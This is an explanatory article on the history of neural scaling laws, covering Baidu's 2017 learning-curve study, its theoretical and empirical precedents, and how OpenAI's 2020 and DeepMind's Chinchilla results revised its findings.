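# Baidu's 2017 paper "Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically" and its place in the history of scaling laws

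## What was known about learning curves before the Baidu paper?

In December 2017, nine researchers at the Chinese internet company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), a study of how a neural network's error shrinks as its training data grows. They found the same simple mathematical pattern in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Formulas of this kind are now called scaling laws. The standard reference for them is a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, and later accounts have presented the Baidu paper as its neglected forerunner. Judging how much of the idea was new in 2017 requires looking at work that goes back at least to the early 1990s.

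### Learning curves and power laws

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on a set of examples. A network can do well on those examples by memorising them, so researchers care more about its generalization error, the error it makes on data it was not trained on. They estimate this error on a validation set that they hold back from training. A learning curve plots generalization error against the amount of training data. Since any single training set may by chance produce an unusually high or low error, the strict definition uses the average error over all training sets of a given size.

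*The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review by Viering and Loog (2021), traces the concept of a learning curve to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 described how many repetitions a person needs to memorise lists of meaningless syllables. He tested recall of the training material itself, not performance on anything new. Many neural network researchers also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against training time, which Viering and Loog call a training curve. Here the term always means a plot with the amount of data on the horizontal axis.

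Many learning curves resemble a power law, a relation of the form

error = α·m^β

where m is the number of training examples. The exponent β is negative, because error falls as data grows, and it sets how steeply. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(error) = log α + β·log m, the equation of a straight line. A power law plotted on two logarithmic axes is therefore straight, with slope β, and the intercept α sets the height of the line without tilting it.

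Small differences in the exponent greatly change how much data is needed to reduce the error by a given amount. With an exponent of −0.5, quadrupling the data halves the error, because 4 to the power −0.5 is one half.

| Exponent | Error left after 4 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6% | 1.4 times as much |
| −1 | 25% | 2 times as much |
| −0.5 | 50% | 4 times as much |
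| −0.1 | 87% | 1,024 times as much |

On most real tasks the error cannot reach zero, because some examples have wrong labels and some inputs are ambiguous even to a perfect predictor. A more realistic formula is error = α·m^β + γ, where the added constant γ is the irreducible error. On logarithmic axes, the curve is straight at first and flattens as the error approaches γ.

### What theory predicted

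An appendix to the Baidu paper derives an exponent of −0.5 from one of the simplest learning problems, estimating how often a fair coin lands heads. After m flips, the model's estimate is the share of heads so far, and its error is the distance between that share and one half. To find the expected error, Hestness and colleagues list all 2^m possible sequences of flips, group together those with the same number of heads, and average the error over the groups, weighting each by its number of sequences. For even m, nearly all the terms cancel, leaving the number of sequences with exactly half heads, divided by 2^(m+1). Stirling's approximation turns this into roughly 1/√(2πm), so the error falls as m^−0.5. The average error is about 4 percentage points after 100 flips, 2 after 400, and 0.4 after 10,000.

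The square root appears because chance deviations partly cancel. The surplus of heads or tails grows only as the square root of the number of flips, m, so dividing by m leaves m^−0.5. Sampling error in opinion polls shrinks at the same rate. The exponent also depends on how one measures error. If the distance is squared, the same coin gives an average of 1/(4m), a power law with exponent −1.

Real learners have more than one quantity to estimate. In the early 1990s, several groups worked out their average behaviour using statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the bulk properties of a gas from its many particles. *Four Types of Learning Curves* (Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto, 1992) derived a different curve for each of four situations. If the labels contain no errors and only one setting of the parameters is correct, error falls as 1/m, where m is the number of training examples.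 Suppose, for instance, that a learner must locate a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1. Each example labelled "above" or "below" rules out part of the scale, and after m random examples the undecided gap around the cut-off is only about 2/m wide. If a range of settings is correct, error falls faster, as 1/m², because the learner becomes less likely to pick a wrong setting and the wrong settings still available do less harm. If the labels are noisy, the error of a deterministic machine falls as 1/√m, as with the coin, while the error of a machine whose answers are themselves probabilistic approaches a floor at rate 1/m.

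In *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993), Amari studied networks that give yes-or-no answers and learn from noiseless labels. He measured error by a form of cross-entropy loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the correct answer. He proved that, whatever the architecture, this loss approaches d/m, where d is the number of parameters and m is the number of training examples. The architecture can change the curve's intercept, through d, but the exponent is always −1. Müller, Finke and colleagues tested the prediction on a supercomputer with small networks in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*. They saw the 1/m decline once the training set was large, and a faster decline at medium sizes. They called Amari's results "universal asymptotic scaling laws", so the phrase "scaling laws" was in use long before the work at Baidu and OpenAI.

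Computer scientists derived bounds on how large the error could be, at worst, after a given number of examples. These bounds often rest on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of data points that a family of models can label in every possible way. They typically shrink as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent of −0.5 or −1, but they predict real learning curves poorly. One reason, according to Viering and Loog, is that such a bound must hold for the worst possible data source, which may differ at every training-set size, whereas a real task has a single fixed source. The real curve only has to stay beneath the bound and may fall much faster. Many bounds also assume that the family contains a model that fits the data correctly, or that the examples far outnumber what the model could memorise, but neural networks often have more parameters than examples. Hestness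 and colleagues describe the bounds as usually loose for real applications, or even vacuous, which means that they allow any error at all.

Theory before 2017 predicted the shape of the curve and a short list of exponents, but not the exponents that the Baidu team would measure, which mostly lay between −0.07 and −0.35. Anyone who wanted the exponent for a real task had to measure it. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) wrote that theoretical understanding was still largely lacking outside models of fixed, finite dimension, where −0.5 and −1 are the norm. Hutter's own toy model can produce any exponent. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) proposes that power laws arise when a learner's environment has a long tail of rare situations, while a uniform environment gives an exponential curve. That would fit language, where most words are rare.

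### Earlier measurements

A group at AT&T Bell Laboratories had done so on a small scale by 1993. Training one network on a full database could take weeks, so engineers compared candidate designs on a small sample and kept the best one. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) pointed out that this can go wrong because learning curves can cross. In their illustration, the best of three classifiers at 10,000 examples is no longer the best beyond 15,000. They proposed measuring each candidate at several modest sample sizes and extrapolating to larger ones.

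Their method uses the training error as well as the test error. With little data a network fits its own examples too well, so its training error starts low and rises, while its test error starts high and falls. Cortes and colleagues assumed that the two approach the same floor γ as mirror images:

test error = γ + α·m^β

training error = γ − α·m^β

Adding the two gives 2γ, a constant, and subtracting them gives 2α·m^β, a pure power law. On logarithmic axes the sum is a flat line and the difference a sloping one, so both are much easier to extend than curves. Statistical-mechanics calculations by Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) supported the assumption, giving this kind of symmetric decline, with an exponent between −0.5 and −1, for networks with many weights.

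The team first tried the method on simple linear classifiers that separated the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Fits to at most 2,560 examples closely predicted the rest of the curve. The more important test compared LeNet, a well-known digit-reading network, with a new variant that had more feature maps. After training on up to 12,000 images, the team could see that the new network would do better, but not by how much, and training on all 60,000 images in the database would take three weeks. Extrapolating from three data points, they predicted that the new network's error at 60,000 images would be less than half that of the old one. They then ran the full training, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

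Three points are weak evidence for a formula with three free constants, and this was a single forecast over a fivefold increase in data. But Cortes and colleagues already had the essentials of later scaling-law work, since they fitted a power law with a floor to small runs and used it to decide whether to do a larger one. They also noticed that harder tasks had smaller exponents, meaning slower learning, which no theory of the time explained. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero, Gupta and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, the Cortes paper was the first to model the performance of a multilayer network as a power law in the size of its training set. They credit the Baidu team with showing that the form holds over many orders of magnitude. That division of credit seems fair. The Baidu paper, which later writers call neglected, does not cite Cortes and colleagues.

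Researchers continued to fit learning curves outside neural networks, and a power law was not always the best fit. Viering and Loog report that Frey and Fisher found it fitted best for decision trees on 12 of 14 datasets, and that Kolachina and colleagues preferred it for machine translation across 30 settings. But a study of decision trees on 121 datasets found that an exponential curve fitted best in 64 cases and a power law in only 13. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) observes that the early studies by Cortes, Frey and Fisher, and Kolachina tended to predict single values with no statement of uncertainty.

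The closest precedent in method came from language processing. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill trained several kinds of learner on growing subsets of a billion-word corpus. The task was confusion set disambiguation, in which a program must choose between words that writers mix up, such as "then" and "than". Hestness and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure resembles their own, and they interpret the results as an apparent power law in average error. Banko and Brill also measured how large a model has to be to fit the data, which hardly anyone else had done. They described the growth as "log-linear", but Hestness and colleagues re-estimated it as a power law with an exponent of about 0.72, so that ten times the data required a model roughly five times as large. However, the learners were not deep networks, and they were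 tested on only one narrow task.

Baidu had already measured a learning curve in its 2016 paper on Deep Speech 2, its speech recognition system for English and Mandarin. The team included Dario Amodei, who later headed Anthropic, and Gregory Diamos, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper. They trained a network of 68 million parameters on varying amounts of speech and recorded the share of words it got wrong. Hestness and colleagues interpreted the gains as following a power law. Because the network stayed the same size throughout, the curve doesn't show what more data could achieve with a network sized to suit it.

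Results in image recognition seemed not to follow a power law. In 2017 Sun and colleagues trained networks on a very large internal collection of images at Google and concluded that performance "increases logarithmically based on volume of training data size". Under a logarithmic rule, every tenfold increase in data adds the same number of percentage points, whereas under a power law it removes the same share of the remaining error. The two are hard to tell apart over a short range. With an exponent of −0.1, for example, two tenfold increases cut an error of 60% to about 48% and then to 38%, and a little noise could hide the difference between a gain of 12 points and one of 10. Over a long range the logarithmic rule must fail, because it eventually predicts scores above the maximum. Viering and Loog reject it for that reason, and Hestness and colleagues called Sun's conclusion curious.

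Nobody had yet run one procedure across several domains while adjusting the size of the network to the amount of data. Without that adjustment, a network eventually runs out of capacity and its learning curve flattens. Researchers can't tell from the curve alone whether the task has reached its irreducible error or the network is too small. To find out, they have to search for the best network size at every amount of data, which multiplies the number of training runs. Earlier theory suggested only that the number of parameters needed should grow as a power of the training set's size, with an exponent between 0.5 and 1.

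## What did the Baidu team measure, and what did it find?

Hestness and colleagues searched for the best network size for each amount of data they tested in their four domains. The experiments used roughly 50 years of GPU time, or 600 GPUs running for a month.

### The method

For each task, the team chose an architecture (network design) that had recently achieved leading results on a large dataset. After reproducing those results, they shuffled the data and took subsets of increasing size, which they called shards. Each shard was about twice as large as the last (0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, then 0.4%), and the largest was 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. Shuffling made even small shards likely to resemble the full dataset. The team evaluated every network on the same validation set, which shared no examples with any shard.

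Next they removed regularization, techniques that keep a network from memorising its training examples. Regularization lowers a network's effective capacity, and the team wanted to know how much capacity each amount of data requires. They did not remove all of it. The reported translation results come from training with dropout, which randomly switches off units in the network, although the exponents were similar without it. For images, the team kept randomly flipping the pictures and altering their colours, which also discourages memorising.

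On the smallest shard, the team trained networks with different numbers of layers and units and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. For each larger shard in turn, they estimated how much the network should grow, trained a random selection of networks near that size, and again kept the best. In most cases they also varied the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many examples the network processes per update). Each shard gave one point on the learning curve, the lowest validation error, and one point on a second curve, the parameter count of the best network, or "best-fit model size".

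### How fast the error fell

In every domain, the team found a range where the points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. The slopes varied widely, and nearly all were shallower than the −0.5 or −1 that theory predicted. The last column of this table is calculated from the exponent β, since halving the error takes 2^(1/|β|) times the data if there is no irreducible error.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
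|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | Share of word pieces wrong | −0.128 | 225 times as much |
| Language modelling, word by word | Cross-entropy loss | −0.066 | 36,000 times as much |
| Language modelling, character by character | Cross-entropy loss | −0.094 | 1,600 times as much |
| Image classification | Share of first guesses wrong | −0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | Share of characters wrong | −0.299 | 10 times as much |

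For language modelling, the last column illustrates the slope and is not a forecast. The word models were trained on between 0.1% and 40% of a billion-word corpus, and over that 400-fold range an exponent of −0.066 lowers the loss by only a third. Halving the loss may be impossible with any amount of data. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019), a follow-up by three members of the team, put the best word models of the time at a loss of 3.37 per word. Half of that is well below the paper's ambitious target of 2.48, which is itself close to an estimated lower bound for English text.

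The exponents also depend on the error measure. With the same image networks and pictures, the team obtained −0.309 for the share of wrong first guesses, −0.350 for cross-entropy loss, and −0.488 for "top-5" error, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. Comparing image errors with language losses therefore mixes a difference in domain with a difference in measure. But the domains still differ on cross-entropy alone, where the exponent for images is about five times that for words.

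The translation exponent is the least certain. The team first trained two networks of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, on every shard. To stay close to the theory's assumptions, they measured classification error and took the median over several training runs. A power law plus a constant fitted both curves to within 0.6%, with exponents of −0.360 and −0.300. The constant is the error at which a network of that size runs out of capacity.

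They then plotted only the best network at each amount of data. This composite curve switches to a larger network whenever the current one starts to flatten, so it stays straight for longer but is shallower than either network's curve at its steepest. The value of −0.128 is partly an extrapolation, because it is what they expected "if we project forward" and the measured error on the largest shards had already drifted above the line.

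### Architecture and optimizer

Within a single task, different architectures and optimizers (the procedures that adjust the parameters) had the same exponent. In the announcement of the study, which the investment site ETF Trends republished, Baidu's researchers called this the most surprising result. A better design lowered the whole line without making it steeper.

The evidence came from three comparisons:

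- **Words.** The team compared LSTMs, a standard network for reading text one word at a time, with recurrent highway networks, which have a different internal structure. The lines were nearly parallel. Going from two LSTM layers to four made the results about 1.5% worse but did not change the slope.
- **Characters.** Switching from plain gradient descent to Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, lowered the loss by about 5%. The exponents were −0.0936 and −0.0954.
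- **Speech.** Deep Speech 2 and a newer network with an attention mechanism, which learns which parts of the recording matter for each output character, had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296.

Hestness and colleagues report slightly inconsistent exponents for word models. In the main text, they give all of them an exponent of −0.0656, to within 1%. In an appendix, they list −0.066 for the LSTMs and −0.070 for the highway networks, a difference of about 6%. Over the range they measured, this would change the loss by only about 2%, but extrapolation magnifies the effect. Halving the loss takes 36,000 times as much data with an exponent of −0.066, but 20,000 times as much with −0.070. The difference could also change which design has the lower loss, since a network that starts with a 1% higher loss but has the steeper exponent would catch up after about 12 times as much data.

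Three pairs are also a narrow basis for a general rule, especially as all the networks in them were recurrent, which means they process a sequence step by step. The team tested only one family of networks for translation and one for images. Later researchers disagree about the rule. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists several studies in which the exponent depends on the architecture, while Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that generic mechanisms set the exponent for all current large language models.

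### How large the network should be

The model size that best fit the data also followed a power law, growing more slowly than the dataset. The exponent was 0.57 for images, 0.69 for two-layer LSTMs and highway networks on words, 0.78 for four-layer LSTMs on words, and 0.78 or 0.92 for character models, depending on the optimizer. Ten times the data therefore required a network about 3.7 times as large for images, 4.9 times for the two-layer LSTMs and highway networks, and up to 8.3 times for characters. One would expect an exponent below 1 if the network learns general patterns, since a network that only stored the data would have to grow as fast as the data.

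This rule was less stable than the one for error. Training the character models with Adam instead of plain gradient descent barely changed the slope of their learning curve, but the best-fit networks had 8 to 11 times as many parameters, and their size grew faster with data. For speech, the team had tried too few model sizes to report a trend in 2017, though the 2019 follow-up lists an exponent of 0.54.

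The speech experiments show why the search over model sizes was necessary. A version of Deep Speech 2 with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio. One with 6 million parameters kept improving until around 860 hours, and one with 87 million stayed near the straight line for longer still. Someone who had trained only the smallest network could easily have concluded that more recordings were useless, when the limit was the network's size.

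### The three regions of a learning curve

Hestness and colleagues sketched a general learning curve with three regions. In the small-data region, the network has too little data to do better than guessing. In the power-law region, each new example helps it predict unseen ones, and the error falls along a straight line on a log-log plot. In the irreducible-error region, the curve flattens again.

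They observed the small-data region directly in image classification. Their dataset, ImageNet, has 1,000 kinds of object, so random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. With fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind, the networks did little better than random guessing. The largest shard had 800 pictures of each kind, so the straight part of the image curve covers only about a 32-fold increase in data.

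The team confirmed the irreducible-error region only in toy problems and inferred that it exists in real applications. They suggested human performance as a rough guide to where it begins. If people working from the same data make fewer errors than the network, the network can probably still improve.

### Runs that left the line

On the largest shards, the error tended to drift above the line in several domains. The team took this as a sign of poor tuning. Word models began to drift at 10% of the corpus and character models at 2%, so the team searched more widely for good settings. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap, and the tuned word models ended up on the line or just above it.

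This makes the law hard to refute, because points on the line count as confirmation and points above it are put down to poor training. The extra effort also went to the points that disagreed with the trend, and it would be natural to stop searching once they reached it. Equally thorough tuning on the small shards might have lowered those points too and made the line shallower. Still, tuning can't push a network's error below what its data allows, so a tuned network that reached the line showed that the predicted error was achievable. The law is less well supported where points above the line were never brought down to it, as with Deep Speech 2 on the largest amounts of audio.

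Viering and Loog object that the team compared the power law with no other type of curve and did not analyze how well it fitted. How much this matters varies by task. If a logarithmic rule agreed with the power law at both ends of the 400-fold range, the two would differ in between by at most about 2% for word models. For images the difference would reach about 14%, because the error fell much further.

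Leaving out the irreducible error could also bias the exponents. If a curve is slowly flattening towards a floor, a straight line through it will be too shallow. Liu and Gore find exponents near −1/3 for the effect of data on large language models once they allow for a floor. But when Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, repeatedly fitted curves to four noisy measurements of an image classifier, the estimated floor varied widely, although the predicted errors were stable. They concluded that comparing the floor, intercept or exponent of different curves is not meaningful when all three are free to vary. The Baidu team's simpler lines avoid that instability but assume that the error is still far above any floor.

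Outsiders could not easily check the fits. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) count about nine training runs behind each of the Baidu laws, presumably including only the best model on each shard. They found no public code, trained networks or table of scores, and no description of the fitting method. Such omissions are common, as only 17 of the 51 papers provided scores or trained networks.

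### Advice to practitioners and hardware designers

The team recommended using learning curves for debugging. If a network's error stops following the line, engineers should suspect the data, the settings or the design before concluding that the error can't go any lower on that task.

They also proposed testing new architectures on small datasets. If two designs have the same exponent, their lines are parallel and never cross, so the design that does better on a small sample will also do better on a large one. Cortes and her colleagues had warned in 1993 that learning curves can cross, so the Baidu team's advice depends on the claim that architecture does not change the exponent. It also requires a sample large enough to be in the power-law region, and the team acknowledged that they had no method for finding that size. Poor initial settings could leave a network performing no better than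 chance even when it had enough data to learn.

Companies deciding whether to collect more data can use the curves to estimate how much a model would improve and how much more computation training would take. According to the 2019 follow-up, the arithmetic needed to process one example grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. With ten times the data, one pass through the training set would then take about 49 times the arithmetic for a word model and 37 times for an image model. The word model's loss would fall by 14%, and the image model's error by 51%.

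The team wanted hardware designers to make similar calculations. Faster chips would bring predictable gains in accuracy, because they would let developers train larger networks on more data. Even a shortcut that reduces accuracy somewhat, such as using less precise numbers, could be worthwhile if the time saved went into more training. The team had run into hardware limits themselves. Their longest runs took six weeks, and the largest networks often did not fit in a GPU's memory.

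In 2019 Hestness and colleagues extended the lines to targets that experts in each field considered desirable. The final column gives the estimated time for one pass through the enlarged dataset on a single processor.

| Task | Error at the time and target | Growth in data | Growth in network | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 3.37 to 2.48 | 100 times | 23 times | 84 years |
| Characters | 1.30 to 0.70 | 971 times | 456 times | 9,600 years |
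| Translation | 28% to 12% | 750 times | 90 times | about 40 years |
| Speech | 9.5% to 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 93 days |
| Images | 19.4% to 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 84 days |

Several of these projections extend to datasets hundreds of times larger than those then in use, and they assume that error does not hit a floor first. Based on the projections, the three researchers recommended chips with much more memory for language models. In a more detailed plan for the word model, they estimated that 2,048 processors and a more efficient network design could cut the time for one pass through the data to about a week.

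The team drew these lessons about computing power without ever plotting error against compute. They fixed the amount of data, looked for the network with the lowest error, and used however much compute that took. Their results can help in choosing a network size for a given dataset, but not in deciding whether to use a fixed compute budget for a larger network or more data.

Three members of the team, Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos, came closer in a short companion paper, *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*. They counted the training steps that language and speech networks needed to come within 1% of their lowest loss. Larger networks needed fewer steps, up to a point, and the number of steps followed a power law in both network size and amount of data. Each step took longer in a larger network, but in one test on existing GPUs the total training time still fell. They used the finding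 to argue for hardware that can split one network across many processors, but did not work out how to divide a fixed budget between network size and data.

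## What did OpenAI's 2020 paper add, and which 2017 findings lasted?

The Baidu team measured two separate curves, one for how error falls as data grows and one for how the best network size grows with data. Neither curve gives the error of a network that is too small or too large for its data. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019), which appeared four months before OpenAI's paper, covered those cases by modeling error as a function of data size and network size together.

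They used six image datasets and three collections of text, and for each one they trained networks on 42 to 49 combinations of network size and data size. Two power laws and a constant, added together, described most of the results:

error = a·D^−α + b·N^−β + γ

Here D is the amount of data, N is the number of parameters and γ is the irreducible error. When data is scarce, the first term dominates and a larger network barely helps, just as more data barely helps when the network is too small and the second term dominates. A further correction covered networks that were so small, or trained on so little data, that they did no better than random guessing.

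The formula also extrapolated well. The team typically predicted the errors of larger runs on ImageNet and on a 100-million-word text to within 5%, using networks with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and at most an eighth of the data. The method took little computation because the team fixed the training settings in advance, whereas Baidu's researchers had needed to search for the best network at every data size, including the largest.

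### Three laws for language models

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) studied one domain, compared with Baidu's four, but tested a much wider range of network sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. It mainly used transformers, which process all the words of a passage in parallel, instead of recurrent networks. The training text was 16 billion words from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words, about 1.4 to a word).

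They fitted a separate power law for each of three limits on performance:

| What limits the network | Exponent | Range covered | Effect of a tenfold increase on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.076 | A million-fold | 16% lower |
| Amount of data | −0.095 | More than a hundredfold | 20% lower |
| Compute, divided in the best way | −0.050 | A hundred-million-fold | 11% lower |

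The data law was closest to Baidu's work. Kaplan and colleagues trained a network of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text and ended each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling. Baidu's word models had already covered a 400-fold range of data, so OpenAI's larger advance was in the other two laws. OpenAI's data exponent is almost the same as Baidu's −0.094 for character models, but the match means little because the two teams used different text, units and networks.

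A transformer's shape had little effect on its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

### Spending a compute budget

Training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so compute is roughly 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed compute budget must therefore choose between a larger network and more text.

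To find the best network size for a fixed compute budget, Kaplan and colleagues wrote the loss as the sum of two terms, one that falls as the network grows and one that falls as training goes on. A larger network gets fewer training steps on the same budget, so reducing one term increases the other. The sum is smallest if training stops with the loss about 10% above the level where it would eventually settle. They assumed that researchers typically trained to within about 2% of that level. They estimated that stopping at 10% with a network 2.7 times as large would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

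Repeating the calculation for larger compute budgets, C, showed that the compute-optimal network size, N, grows as C^0.73 and the amount of training text, D, as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the optimal network is 5.4 times as large but is trained on only 1.9 times as much text.

This made the result much easier to use for planning large models. Baidu's curves started from the size of a dataset, but text was plentiful on the web, and large language models were limited by computing power. Kaplan and colleagues could start from a compute budget and work out a network size, an amount of text and an expected loss before training began. They could also estimate the effect of choosing the wrong size; a network between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20% more compute.

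*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links the allocation rule to the development of very large models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2020 paper, have said that the discovery of scaling laws led them to build ever larger systems.

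### Different rules for model size

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revisited the allocation problem and concluded instead that network size and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. People usually call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained to test it.

For 100 times as much data, the rules prescribe very different increases in network size. The figures below follow from the published exponents.

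| Rule | Question it answers | Growth in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, word models | Which network has the lowest error on a fixed dataset? | 24 times |
| OpenAI, overfitting | How large can a network be before a shortage of data noticeably raises its loss? | 500 times |
| OpenAI, compute | How should one divide a fixed compute budget? | 250,000 times |
| Chinchilla | How should one divide a fixed compute budget? | 100 times |

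OpenAI's rule for avoiding overfitting is that data should grow at least as fast as N^0.74, where N is the number of parameters, so a network eight times as large needs at least about five times the data. In Baidu's results, the best-fit network grew as the size of the dataset to the power 0.69, so data grew faster than parameters. Chinchilla later shifted the balance back towards data, but this doesn't prove Baidu right, because Baidu measured the best fit to a fixed dataset and not the best use of a compute budget. Baidu's exponent could therefore be correct for its own networks whichever allocation rule is right.

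In Kaplan and colleagues' equations, a larger network always has a lower loss on the same data, although the gains shrink towards zero. Baidu's question of which network size is best for a given amount of data therefore has no finite answer. Kaplan's team used dropout on every network and stopped each run before overfitting could worsen the results. The Baidu team had removed most such protections, which probably helps explain why it found a best size.

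Only the last two rows of the table conflict, and the evidence favours DeepMind. Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens with a similar amount of compute. At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, GPT-3's compute budget would have been enough to train a model with about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

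One of DeepMind's three methods used the same kind of formula as Rosenfeld and colleagues, a sum of two power laws and a constant. If the network sees each token only once, the formula implies that the best size grows as C^(α/(α+β)). When the two exponents are equal, this is C^0.5, and size and data grow in proportion. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues found that an error by the DeepMind team had made the fitting software stop too early. The corrected fit agrees with the other two methods.

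### Why OpenAI's allocation was wrong

The 2020 paper's scaling laws eventually contradicted each other. Data had to grow as C^0.54 to avoid overfitting, but the paper's rule for allocating compute let it grow only as C^0.27. With enough compute, the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allowed for that amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues put this point at roughly a trillion parameters, with a wide margin of error, and conjectured that language models might reach their maximum performance there. Chinchilla's rule, under which data grows as C^0.5, nearly removes the contradiction. OpenAI's data law then lets the loss fall as C^−0.048, almost as fast as the C^−0.050 that its compute law predicts.

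Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute the mistake to small networks, uncounted parameters and a fixed warm-up period. They cite Porian and colleagues (2024) and Pearce and Song (2024).

The uncounted parameters are in the embedding, a table that gives the network a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left the table out because this made their curves cleaner. The table is a minor part of a large network but can hold most of the parameters in a small one. One of their small networks had about 0.4 million parameters by their count and another 6.4 million in the table. Between that network and their largest, their count rises about 3,750-fold, but the full count rises only about 230-fold. Leaving out the table therefore made the best network size seem to grow much faster with compute than it did.

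For nearly every network, Kaplan and colleagues raised the learning rate from zero over the first 3,000 training steps. This warm-up used about 1.6 billion tokens, more than a network with fewer than 80 million parameters should need for its entire training by Chinchilla's ratio. The warm-up wasted much of the smallest compute budgets and favoured very small networks at those budgets, because they could process enough tokens to finish it. This also exaggerated how quickly the best network size grows with compute.

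In June 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) reviewed the usual explanation, that the two teams counted parameters differently. In July, Diogo Almeida, who had worked on large models at OpenAI, reopened the question in a blog post, "Scaling Laws, Honestly". He argued instead that the original law had a bug, according to an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*. OpenAI had given every network the same 130 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to almost zero by the end of training. Progress slows when the learning rate gets that low, so the networks appeared to have learned all they could and more data looked useless.

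This part of the complaint was not new, since DeepMind had criticised the fixed learning-rate schedule in 2022. Porian and colleagues had also tested its effect by reproducing OpenAI's rule and correcting its faults one at a time. They arrived at Chinchilla's rule without needing to adjust how the learning rate fell, so the schedule may have contributed to the difference but is unlikely to be the main cause. Nobody in the dispute defends OpenAI's 2020 allocation.

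Sander Dieleman, a DeepMind researcher who publicised the post, said the bug had probably led the industry to waste a huge amount of compute on oversized, undertrained models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at 2023 compute levels, switching from OpenAI's rule to Chinchilla's improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7, but they add that nobody knows how closely many developers followed either rule.

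Developers no longer follow Chinchilla closely either. A smaller network is cheaper to run, so training it on far more text than the rule recommends can save money overall. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that leading models are trained on up to 100 times the recommended amount.

### Do power laws hold across domains?

The power-law pattern is the 2017 finding that has lasted best. Rosenfeld and colleagues found power laws in both images and text, and later in 2020 Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI extended the language results to images, video and mathematics. Researchers at the leading laboratories still depend on the pattern. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss "can be used to forecast the strength of a model after its pretraining", the first and longest stage of training.

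The exact form and the exponents have been less stable, so an exponent from one study doesn't reliably predict the exponent in another. Baidu and OpenAI both fitted straight lines without subtracting an irreducible loss. Later teams usually subtract one first, which makes the exponent larger in magnitude. For compute, Kaplan and colleagues found −0.050 without subtracting it, and Gundlach and colleagues found −0.093 after doing so. Gundlach and colleagues also list −0.154 for the DeepMind team, which used different text and divided it into tokens differently.

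### Does architecture change the exponent?

Baidu's most surprising claim was that a better design lowers the learning curve without making it steeper. The record since then is mixed.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) supports the claim with a statistical analysis of published models. When the researchers let the exponents change over time, those changes accounted for a negligible share of progress. A statistical model that let only the exponents improve predicted the data about as badly as one that assumed no progress.

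Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks Baidu had used to model words, and transformers of up to 29 million parameters, and compared the compute each needed to reach a given loss. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much at a modest target and 29 times as much at a harder one, so the transformer's curve was steeper. But a transformer without most of the design improvements made since 2017 had almost the same exponent as a modern one, and changing the optimizer also made little difference to the exponent. LSTMs with one layer had a steeper curve than those with two, whereas Baidu had found equal slopes for two and four layers.

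These comparisons use compute, whereas Baidu's claim was about data. A design could use compute more efficiently without learning faster from each additional example. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that less thorough tuning may also have hurt the LSTMs' results. They cite a 2022 study of translation by Bansal and colleagues that, like Baidu's, found little change in the exponent, and a 2021 study of speech by Droppo and Elibol that found steeper curves for transformers than for LSTMs. Baidu's claim seems right for optimizers and modest redesigns but probably wrong for the change from LSTMs to transformers, the most important one since 2017.

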